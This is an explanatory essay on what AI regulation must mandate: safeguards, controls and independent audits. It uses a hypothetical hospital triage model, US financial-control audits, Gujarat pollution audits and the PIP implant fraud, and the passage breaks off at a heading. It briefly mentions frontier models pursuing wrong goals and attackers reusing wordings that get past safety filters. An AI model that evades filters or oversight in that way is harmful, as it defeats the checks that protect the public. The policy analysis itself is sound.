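# Safeguards, controls and audits for high-risk AI: what a regulation has to mandate to be effective

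## How safeguards, controls and audits fit together

Governments often regulate dangerous products and services by placing duties on the companies that provide them. A company may have to build protections into what it sells, run procedures that keep those protections working, and let an outsider check the procedures. Banks, drug makers and airlines have had such duties for decades. In the 2020s legislators began writing them for artificial intelligence, but not all AI laws include the same ones. Some require protections and leave most of the checking to the company, while a New York City law requires an outside check and very little else.

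A safeguard is a measure that directly prevents or limits a harm, such as a filter, a human review step or a restriction on who may use a system. A control is an organisational procedure that keeps a safeguard in place and working, and shows when it has failed. In an audit, someone independent of the people responsible examines evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. That conclusion gives its readers assurance, which is justified confidence about something they cannot check themselves.

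Other sources define these terms differently. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists "safeguards" as a synonym for security controls, and its *control* entry covers any measure that modifies risk. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides checks into "controls" and "testing" and counts a human fallback as a control. The narrower definitions used here are useful because a human reviewer and the procedure that keeps the reviewer doing the job fail in different ways and leave different evidence.

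### A triage model in a hospital

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 referral letters a week from family doctors. An AI model reads each letter, marks it urgent or routine, and attaches a confidence score. If the score is below 90 percent, as it is for about 150 letters a week, a nurse decides instead.

The nurse rule is the safeguard, but letters that the model gets wrong with high confidence never reach the nurse. The rule therefore works only as far as the model's scores are accurate. Of the letters it scores at 90 percent, the model should get about nine in ten right. Engineers call such a model calibrated, and Buscemi et al. include calibration in their list of things to test.

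The hospital adds two controls to the rule. First, a senior doctor must approve every change to a clinic's confidence threshold before it takes effect. Each of the 20 clinics has its own threshold, which staff adjust about once a month. Second, a clerk counts the missed referrals every Monday. These are patients whom the model marked routine and no nurse reviewed, but who turned out to need urgent care.

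Once a year an outside auditor picks 60 of the year's 240 threshold changes at random from the system's own log and asks to see the sign-off for each. She starts from the log because the folder of signed forms leaves out any change that nobody signed. She then picks several weeks and repeats the clerk's count for them from the patient records. Auditors distinguish design effectiveness, which is whether the sign-off procedure would stop a careless change if everyone followed it, from operating effectiveness, which is whether everyone did follow it all year.

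She also needs audit criteria, the benchmarks for judging what she finds. A missed referral could mean a patient who ends up in the emergency department within 14 days, or any patient whom a specialist later moves up the list. The two definitions give different totals, even when the counting is perfect. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the international board that writes rules for auditors, makes the same point with customer satisfaction, which one firm might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. The board adds that criteria unsuitable for a thorough audit are also unsuitable for a light one, and vice versa, so extra audit work can't make up for a bad definition.

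### Taking away one part at a time

Without the nurse rule, the model's label becomes final for all 1,000 letters. The Monday count goes up, so the staff who read it notice within weeks. The auditor may well confirm that the count is exact, but her verdict depends on her criteria. If they cover only whether the hospital signs and counts as its procedures prescribe, the hospital passes the audit even though patients are waiting.

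With the rule restored but the controls removed, a manager responds to a backlog among the nurses in March by lowering the thresholds from 90 percent to 70. The letters that reach a nurse fall from 150 a week to 40, but nobody signs a form or keeps a count. The nurses notice the lighter workload and have little reason to complain. Specialists are the first to see harm, but each meets only one or two late patients and cannot recognise a pattern. An auditor who comes in December finds no forms to sample and no count to repeat. She can test the model as it stands that day, but she can say almost nothing about the previous nine months, and the next threshold change may undo her finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Controls produce the evidence for the time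 between audits.

Without the audit, a conscientious hospital would keep signing and counting, and no patient would be worse off on the day the auditor stopped coming. But the clerk works for the department that the count judges. Over a year or two, borderline cases may drop out of the count, and the senior doctor may start signing forms in batches on Friday, after the changes have already gone live. Some of the staff would know, but the board, the regulator and the patients would see the same tidy reports as before. Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Whether such decay is common enough to justify the cost of auditors is an empirical question that an invented hospital cannot settle.

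### What an audit is not

People use "audit" loosely, especially in writing about AI. An evaluation measures how a model behaves. For example, someone runs 500 old letters with known outcomes through the triage model and counts the errors. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats an audit as a formal process and an evaluation as the test inside it. A developer can evaluate its own model at any time, with no stated criteria and no duty to tell anyone the result.

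ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the two main international standards bodies, defines certification as a third party's statement that a product, process or organisation has been shown to meet specified requirements. If the maker issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. An audit may supply the grounds for a certificate, or it may end in a list of failures and no certificate. The standards bodies note that neither kind of statement is in itself a legal guarantee.

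A regulator's inspectors have public authority, so they can usually choose when to visit, demand entry, and follow a bad finding with an order or a fine. A private auditor gets access through a contract, or because a law requires the company to admit one, and can only report what it finds.

Research on AI audits blurs most of these distinctions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for tests of the technology and "assurance" for the whole process, partly because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature, sets three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an examination of the whole system rather than its components. Fewer than 5 percent of the studies it covers refer to an established standard or certification,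 and about two-thirds of the audits in them are concepts or proposals. By these criteria, much of what researchers publish as AI auditing is evaluation or a plan for an audit.

### Who checks whom

Large organisations have several layers of internal checks before any outsider reviews their work. These layers are usually described using the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, revised in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) sets out the roles. The first line is the managers and operating staff who own the day-to-day risk; in the hospital, these are the nurses, the engineers and the head of triage. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists, who would read the Monday count, ask why it jumped, and object to a sloppy sign-off form. The third line is internal audit, which re-checks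 everyone else's work and reports to the board, so that the head of triage cannot quietly suppress a finding. An internal audit chief who also takes on second-line work ends up reviewing that work, so the IIA calls for extra protections of independence in its *Statements of Position*.

*AI auditing* (2024) counts an in-house examination as an audit if the team is adequately separate from the people who built the system, regardless of who pays the team. ISO/IEC's vocabulary is stricter and calls any check by the organisation itself a first-party check, even when the organisation brings in a consultant and controls the work. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also distinguishes an external auditor, whom the organisation hires, from a third-party auditor, whom it does not. What matters to a patient is who could suppress a bad result. The board can suppress an internal auditor's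 report. It has a harder time suppressing an outsider's report if the law requires publication, but it may still have picked the outsider.

The regulator comes last and may never look at a referral letter. It can read audit reports, inspect a few hospitals itself, or make sure that somebody checks the auditors. Accreditation is formal recognition that a checking body is competent and impartial.

A law can also leave the checking of safeguards to the company itself. The US Safeguards Rule, which protects customer data at financial institutions, uses the same vocabulary. eCFR's *§ 314.4 Elements*, which sets out the rule's main duties, requires a firm to implement safeguards, adopt procedures for managing changes, and regularly test or monitor "the safeguards' key controls". Unless it has effective continuous monitoring, the firm must try to break into its own systems once a year and scan them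 for known weaknesses at least every six months. A designated person must report to the board in writing at least annually. The section does not require an outside auditor. The firm must notify the regulator of a breach involving the data of 500 or more consumers within 30 days of discovering it.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The IAASB recognises two levels of assurance, so two auditors who examine the same hospital and find nothing wrong can still give the public conclusions of very different strength. Under reasonable assurance, the auditor states that the information meets the criteria in all material respects. Under limited assurance, she states only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest that it does not.

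Limited assurance takes less work. The auditor may rely on interviews and on comparing totals, look at quarterly figures where monthly ones exist, examine fewer items, and do little or no testing of controls. Suppose she picks ten of the hospital's 240 threshold changes at random and finds that all ten were signed. If 60 of the 240 were unsigned, she would still get this result about one time in twenty. With a sample of 60, she would have the same chance of finding no unsigned changes if only ten of the 240 were unsigned.

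An organisation's controls affect how much work the auditor has to do. IAASB splits the risk of a wrong conclusion into inherent risk (the figures are wrong before anyone checks them), control risk (the organisation's own procedures fail to prevent or catch the error) and detection risk (the auditor misses it too). Auditing textbooks multiply the three. If the yearly total of missed referrals has a 40 percent chance of being badly wrong before any checks, and the hospital's procedures let a quarter of such errors through, then an auditor who wants a final risk of 5 percent can miss half of the errors that remain. Without those procedures, she can miss only one in eight. IAASB regards these risks as matters of judgement that nobody can measure precisely, so the example shows only the direction of the effect. The need for extra checking is one reason why audits of organisations without controls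 tend to be either expensive or weak.

Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors work from samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The public often believes that an audit guarantees more, such as the absence of fraud. Brundage and colleagues call the difference between that belief and the auditor's narrower mandate the "expectations gap". They also propose a four-level scale of assurance for AI companies, from limited assurance up to audits that can detect deliberate deception. A law that requires an audit without specifying its level of assurance encourages companies to buy a cheaper, weaker one.

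### Two kinds of high-risk AI

Legislators have judged two kinds of AI dangerous enough to require duties like these. The first kind helps make consequential decisions about people, such as who gets an interview, a loan or a hospital bed. The EU AI Act calls the uses it lists "high-risk AI systems", and Buscemi and colleagues describe them as applications whose failures may harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital's model is of this first kind.

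The other is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them. Brundage and colleagues include models up to one year behind the state of the art. The worry here is less about a single bad decision than that someone could use a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, that the model could pursue the wrong goal, or that someone could steal a copy of it. The EU AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

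Both kinds need safeguards, but they need different evidence that the safeguards work. The hospital misses a few patients in an ordinary month, so a weekly count of missed patients helps show whether its safeguards are working. A developer whose filter blocks help with biological weapons hopes for no failures at all. A long run without failures could mean that the filter works or that nobody has seriously tried to get past it, so most of the evidence has to come from people who attack the filter on purpose.

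The two kinds also overlap, since a hospital can build its triage tool on a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a downstream user is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

### Two meanings of "effective"

Calling a regime effective means either that it reduces harm, so that fewer patients wait too long than would have without it, or that somebody can demonstrate this reduction to a person who has no reason to trust the hospital.

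An audit is neither necessary for a safeguard to work nor proof that it does. A hospital with careful nurses and no auditor may be saving lives without being able to prove it. Another may get a clean audit report for a sign-off procedure that helps nobody, because the model's confidence scores were meaningless from the start. Showing that a safeguard saves lives requires comparing outcomes, such as missed referrals before and after the nurse rule, or in hospitals with and without it. An audit of one hospital does not make this comparison, but it gives outsiders grounds to believe the numbers used in it.

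A regulator that drops the audit requirement therefore has to get trustworthy numbers through its own inspectors, the courts, or data that outsiders can test. Otherwise the public has to take the first claim on trust.

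## Financial reporting in the United States: controls required by law and audited

US law requires a large listed company to keep controls over its bookkeeping, assess them every year and pay an outside auditor to test them. It also requires a public board to inspect the auditor. The system is more than twenty years old, so researchers have had time to measure some of its costs and some of the problems it catches.

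### Enron, WorldCom and the Act of 2002

Enron, a Houston energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after it emerged that the company had used partnerships controlled by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning slightly more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit, and Andersen staff shredded Enron files as the company came under investigation. In June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company and another Andersen client, admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as long-term investments. Its internal auditors had discovered the entries, which turned a loss into a profit because a company deducts running costs from profit at once but spreads the cost of an investment over many years.

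Both companies had passed their audits, and a 1977 law already required listed companies to maintain internal accounting controls. But at most companies no outsider had to report on whether those controls worked, and the audit profession largely reviewed itself. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which addressed both problems.

Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement, that they are responsible for the controls and have recently evaluated them, and that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. They must also sign a certificate under section 906, and they face up to 20 years in prison if they willfully make a false statement in it.

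Section 404(a) requires management to publish its own assessment of the controls over financial reporting each year. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to separately evaluate and attest to that assessment, as the accounting firm Weaver explains in *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*. Smaller companies must comply only with 404(a). These are mainly companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands and, since 2020, many with annual revenue below $100 million.

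The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that writes standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

### From a journal entry to an opinion

Auditors follow the PCAOB's *AS 2201* in 404(b) audits. Suppose the company being audited has WorldCom's weak point. Its accountants can post manual journal entries, which move sums between accounts, and they post about 2,000 a year. Before an entry takes effect, a second accountant must check it against supporting documents. The auditor treats an error of $10 million or more as material, meaning large enough to matter to an investor.

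The auditor starts with the published accounts, asks what could go wrong in each significant one, and tests only the controls that address a reasonable possibility of a material error. Booking costs as investments would be such an error, and the second accountant's check addresses it. To confirm that she understands the process, she often follows one transaction from its origin to the ledger, using the same documents and software as the staff. The PCAOB calls this a walkthrough. She must also look at senior management, because a finance chief who can overrule the second accountant makes the check ineffective.

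Next she tests the design by asking whether the check would stop a false entry if competent people with the right authority followed it as written. It would fail if the second accountant saw only an amount and an account code, or if entries below $10 million skipped the check and staff could split a large entry into smaller ones.

To find out whether a check works in practice, the auditor can ask the staff, watch them, inspect the paperwork or redo the check herself. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from weakest evidence to strongest, and does not accept asking alone as sufficient. Redoing the check shows whether the documents supported the entry, while a signature shows only that somebody signed. The auditor should also vary her tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them.

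The auditor's opinion on the controls applies to a single date, the end of the financial year. If a check failed until August, the company can repair it, run it long enough for the auditor to test it, and still get a clean opinion as of December 31. But if she wants to rely on the check when she audits the accounts, she needs evidence that it worked for the whole period she relies on. An AI regulation that copied only the year-end opinion could leave most of the year untested.

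If three of the 60 entries she redoes have no documents behind them, she has found a deficiency. She grades it by how likely a misstatement is to get through and how large it could be. The most serious grade is a material weakness, which the PCAOB defines as a deficiency that creates a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material misstatement. One grade below is a significant deficiency, which still deserves the attention of the people who oversee the accounts. The missing documents could amount to a material weakness even if all 60 entries are correct.

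Even if the company's internal auditors review every entry above $5 million after each quarter, that review is too coarse to make up for the failed check, because it would catch one false entry of $10 million but miss three of $4 million. Some findings are almost enough on their own to indicate a material weakness, such as fraud of any size by senior managers, or a material error that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed.

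One material weakness is enough for an adverse opinion on the controls as a whole, even if the accounts are right and the auditor approves them in the same report. If management restricts the auditor's work, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. The PCAOB also bars management from basing its assessment on the auditor's tests, and it does not count the auditor's work as one of the company's controls, so an audit can't substitute for missing controls.

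### How much testing is enough

To plan her direct testing of the accounts, an auditor multiplies the same three risks as in the hospital example. The EU's rules for auditing large online platforms also use this audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 percent and puts inherent risk at 80 percent. If her tests of the controls justify a control risk of 25 percent, she can accept a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.25), or 25 percent. If she cannot rely on the controls at all, control risk is 100 percent, and the detection risk she can accept drops to 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or 6.25 percent.

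How much extra work this takes depends on the test. Suppose 2 percent of a very large pile of invoices are false, and the auditor will discover the problem if she draws at least one of them. If she draws 69 invoices at random, she will miss all the false ones about a quarter of the time, since 0.98 to the power of 69 is roughly 0.25. To cut that chance to 6.25 percent, she needs to draw 138 invoices, twice as many.

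Good controls reduce the amount of direct testing an auditor must do, but the PCAOB still requires some for every claim in the accounts that could plausibly be materially wrong. The auditor also may not conclude that a control works because she found no errors in the accounts, since there may have been no errors for the control to catch.

The model's weakness is that it multiplies the two risks as if they were independent. A control risk of 25 percent and a detection risk of 25 percent give a combined risk of 6.25 percent only if an error that gets past the company's controls is no harder than usual for the auditor to find. A dishonest finance chief breaks that assumption, because the same person can overrule the control and forge the document the auditor will ask for. The standard warns that collusion and management override can defeat controls. The model is therefore better suited to careless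 errors than to the kind of fraud that led to the Act.

For a control that operates thousands of times a year, the control risk figure often comes from a sample. If a check fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a sample with no failures, which is close to 3/*n*. For 60 entries with no failures, the bound is 4.9 percent, or about 100 of the company's 2,000 entries. The bound was slightly lower for the hospital because the same sample size covered a quarter of its 240 threshold changes. With one failure in 60, the bound rises to nearly 8 percent. The auditor would need about 300 draws with no failures to lower it to 1 percent.

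The draws must also be random. Sixty entries from March reveal little about December, when the pressure to meet a profit target is greatest.

### What the outside opinion adds

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above and just below $75 million in publicly held shares, because those below could postpone section 404. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so a difference between them is probably due to the law. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees. It also made reported earnings more cautious, as Congress intended, but on balance it lowered the market value of small companies. His estimate doesn't separate the effect of the auditor's opinion from that of management's assessment, and it comes from the first years of compliance, under a standard later replaced by PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), the forerunner of AS 2201.

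*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) isolates the auditor's part by studying small companies that assessed their own controls but were exempt from getting an auditor's opinion on them. It estimates that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. It also estimates that earnings were $719 million lower at companies that left weaknesses unrepaired, and that $935 million in market value losses were delayed because investors did not know about the weaknesses. The estimate of savings is the most reliable of the three, because the other two required inferring which companies had hidden weaknesses. A delayed fall in a share price also mostly shifts a loss from one group of investors to another.

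Evidence on misstatements is weaker. The US Government Accountability Office (2013), in *Internal Controls*, found that exempt companies were generally more likely than non-exempt ones to have to correct their published accounts between 2005 and 2011. Exempt companies are smaller and have thinner finance departments, so they might well have made more errors anyway. But auditors also look less closely at exempt companies, so more of their errors may go undetected and uncorrected, and the true difference could be larger. Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, concluded that for small companies a management report alongside an ordinary audit may be a cost-effective alternative to an internal control audit.

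The SEC now wants to rely on that alternative much more widely. In May 2026 it proposed to require an auditor's opinion on controls only from companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares for two consecutive years, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Other companies would still have their accounts audited and management would still assess the controls (Cooley, *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*, 2026). The SEC estimates that the proposal would newly exempt 26.7 percent of companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. The law professor Georgiev (2026) objects that going without the auditor's opinion would become the default for about 81 percent of domestic companies, although Congress meant the lighter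 rules to be a temporary stage for new companies.

The proposal looks much milder when measured by share value instead of the number of companies. Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* gives the SEC's estimate that the 19.2 percent of companies still under the full rules account for 93.5 percent of all publicly held shares by value. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so a company's size limits what its investors can lose. Size doesn't limit the harm from AI in the same way, because a developer with 50 employees could release a model that harms people who never bought anything from it. An exemption based on company size would then leave out firms that the rules should cover.

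### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors review selected audits and ask whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. If it did not, the board describes the audit as deficient in its published report. The board withholds its criticisms of a firm's internal quality control for 12 months. It publishes them if the firm has not dealt with them by then, as it did for two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026).

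The rate of deficient audits, which the PCAOB put at 46 percent in 2023, has fallen quickly. The latest figures come from parts of 780 audits at 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

| Firms inspected | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| US Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six US members of global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
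| Other US firms, inspected annually | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

These rates do not describe audits in general, because inspectors choose audits mostly by risk, as Thomson Reuters notes in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026). A deficient audit also does not mean that the accounts were wrong, as the audit industry's own body, the Center for Audit Quality, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The Center counts one correction of published accounts among 312 audits that inspectors reviewed in 2025.

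George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the firms improved so much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the Big Four's drop from 20 to 8 percent was random. Firms can privately contest a draft report's findings before the board and then ask the SEC for a review. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings, but says this is speculation. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, as Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

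Kramer's odds rule out luck, but the inspectors may have picked different kinds of audits. His trend line also starts in 2022, so it leaves out earlier years when the rate was lower. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* reports that the Big Four's rate was 12 percent in 2020 and 16 percent in 2021 before it jumped to 26 percent. The jump came when a tougher chair, Erica Williams, arrived, and the latest fall came after she left in July 2025. The rate probably depends on how strict the inspectors are as well as how good the audits are, and an outsider cannot separate the two. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that audit regulators in other countries had slightly more findings in 2025 than in 2024.

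In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, according to Deloitte's *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget* (2026). The board completed 28 enforcement actions over audits in 2025 before Williams left and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026).

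The board still operates, however. A new quality-control standard for audit firms takes effect on December 15, 2026 (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). In November the board set up five enforcement units, one of them for "super intelligence", the federal government's current term for AI (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). Legislators who want a similar board for AI auditors, as Brundage and colleagues propose, should expect that a later government can weaken it through appointments and budgets without repealing any law.

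### What would work for AI

Much of AS 2201 would transfer to an AI developer with little change. An engineer who wants to loosen a filter can be required to get approval, like an accountant who wants to post a journal entry, and an auditor can sample the approvals, redo some of them and check whether the approver could have refused. The definition of a material weakness also transfers well. It lets an auditor fail a company whose controls could let a serious harm through, even if none has occurred yet.

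The rule on automated controls needs more care when applied to AI. The PCAOB lets an auditor skip the yearly retest of a fully automated control after verifying that nobody has changed it and that the company's procedures for changing software work. This makes sense for a program that rejects any invoice without an order number. But a filter trained on examples to recognise dangerous requests can get worse even if nobody changes it, because users learn new ways to phrase the requests. Developers also change their AI systems far more often than companies change their accounting software. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

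The biggest obstacle to auditing AI controls in the same way is the lack of detailed criteria. Accountants have detailed, public rules on when a cost counts as an investment, and WorldCom's entries broke those rules regardless of what its managers thought. The PCAOB also requires the auditor to judge controls by the same recognised framework that management used, so neither side can invent a convenient one. No comparable rules specify how often a filter against biological weapons may fail or which requests it must refuse. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check developers against their own safety policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices, and that auditors be allowed to define their own measures. Until the regulations are specific, a developer that promises little will pass an audit more easily than one that promises a lot, and two competent auditors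 could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

Financial errors are also all measured in money, so an auditor can add a $4 million error in one division to a $7 million error in another and compare the total with her $10 million threshold. An auditor of an AI system has no common unit for adding a leaked medical record to a successful cyberattack. Many business transactions also leave a second record with a bank, a customer or a supplier, which the auditor can ask for directly, whereas usually only the developer has an AI system's logs.

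Sampling is the hardest part of financial auditing to apply to rare and deliberate harms from AI. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a filter misses fewer than one dangerous request in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent trials without a miss. Even that result would hold only for requests like those in the trials. Sampling is also less informative about attacks than about journal entries, because an attacker who finds one wording that gets past the filter will reuse it and pass it on.

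## Pollution audits in Gujarat and breast implants in Europe: who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Large US companies choose and pay their financial auditors, but the PCAOB re-examines a sample of the audits. Companies in other industries also hire their own auditors, often with much weaker checks on the auditors' work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment that tested a different arrangement on factories in Gujarat, India. There is no comparable experiment for medical devices, but court records from the French breast implant scandal show in detail how a company deceived the auditor it had chosen.

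### Gujarat's market for audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each plant hired a certified audit firm. The auditors had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

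The court foresaw the conflict of interest. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and each of its teams could audit at most 15 plants a year. The regulator could strike off a firm that filed an inaccurate report and void the firm's other reports. A plant that did not file an audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity.

The rules were strict, but at the prices auditors charged, many were probably not taking all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants that reported a payment paid 24,000 on average, and plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000, then about $200. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on and hardly reviewed them. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the regulator was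 ignoring them, and lost.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

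Even if only one measurement in five is checked, an auditor who repeatedly invents readings is likely to face a check. If an auditor invents readings at ten plants, and each plant has an independent 20 percent chance of a repeat visit, the chance that none of the ten is revisited is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 percent.

### Honest readings and cleaner water

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also measured pollution at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit.

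| Dust readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The colleges did not find the same cluster just below the limit. They would have if it had come from plants spending only enough on filters to comply. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one.

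Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had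 long records of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty.

The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, apparently because they had the most to fear from the regulator. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases. For readings less than 50 percent above the limit, it did so in under 10 percent of cases. Honest audits made the worst polluters easier to catch. If the regulator had never punished anyone, accurate reports would probably have changed little.

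The reform also did little about plants that avoided the audit. Between 26 and 36 percent of the plants in each group filed no report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old system these plants included some of the dirtiest.

### Which part of the package worked

The experiment shows that the reforms together made auditors more honest and reduced pollution from the plants. It cannot show how much random assignment or the central pool contributed separately, because every plant under the new system got both from the start.

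The evidence on pay for accuracy is somewhat better. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants when the bonus began. This looks like an effect of the bonus, but the bonus may not be the only cause. The researchers did not randomise its timing, and the number of audit firms working under the new system also rose that year, from 18 to 27.

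Weaker evidence suggests that repeat measurements may make auditors more accurate. At plants under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked one of the firms' other clients, probably because the firms realised that someone might check them there too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditor, firms known for leniency would win more business even if repeat checks occasionally caught them. If auditors were randomly assigned but their fee was not regulated, they might be unable to afford the measurements. If the fee rose without repeat checks, auditors could keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to the plant, and go on inventing readings. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment did not test them, and a regulator that copies only the cheapest part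 cannot expect the same result.

The researchers put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300, though they call the figures far from definitive. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors, so someone would have had to check the colleges too.

### The implants that passed every audit

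Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants in Europe and beyond. EU law required manufacturers to get approval for such implants from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to check products against legal requirements before sale. The EU AI Act also uses notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems. A manufacturer could choose any notified body designated for its kind of product, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

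TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. The controls in a quality system are written procedures for designing, making and checking the product. In 2004 TÜV certified the implant design, which specified a medical gel made by the US company Nusil. But PIP had been filling many implants with cheap industrial silicone since October 2002. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. PIP went into liquidation, and French courts convicted its managers of fraud.

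TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, described how PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel whenever they knew an audit was coming. The company also deleted its purchases of the gel from its computer records.

However, PIP did not falsify its records for the approved gel. They showed no purchases in 2004, although PIP made about 20,000 implants that year. TÜV argued that to notice this, it would have had to separate one gel from many other materials and allow for old stock. But old stock was an unlikely explanation, because PIP's purchases had fallen sharply since 2002 and it made as many implants in 2004 as in the previous three years combined. An auditor could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

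### What TÜV had to check

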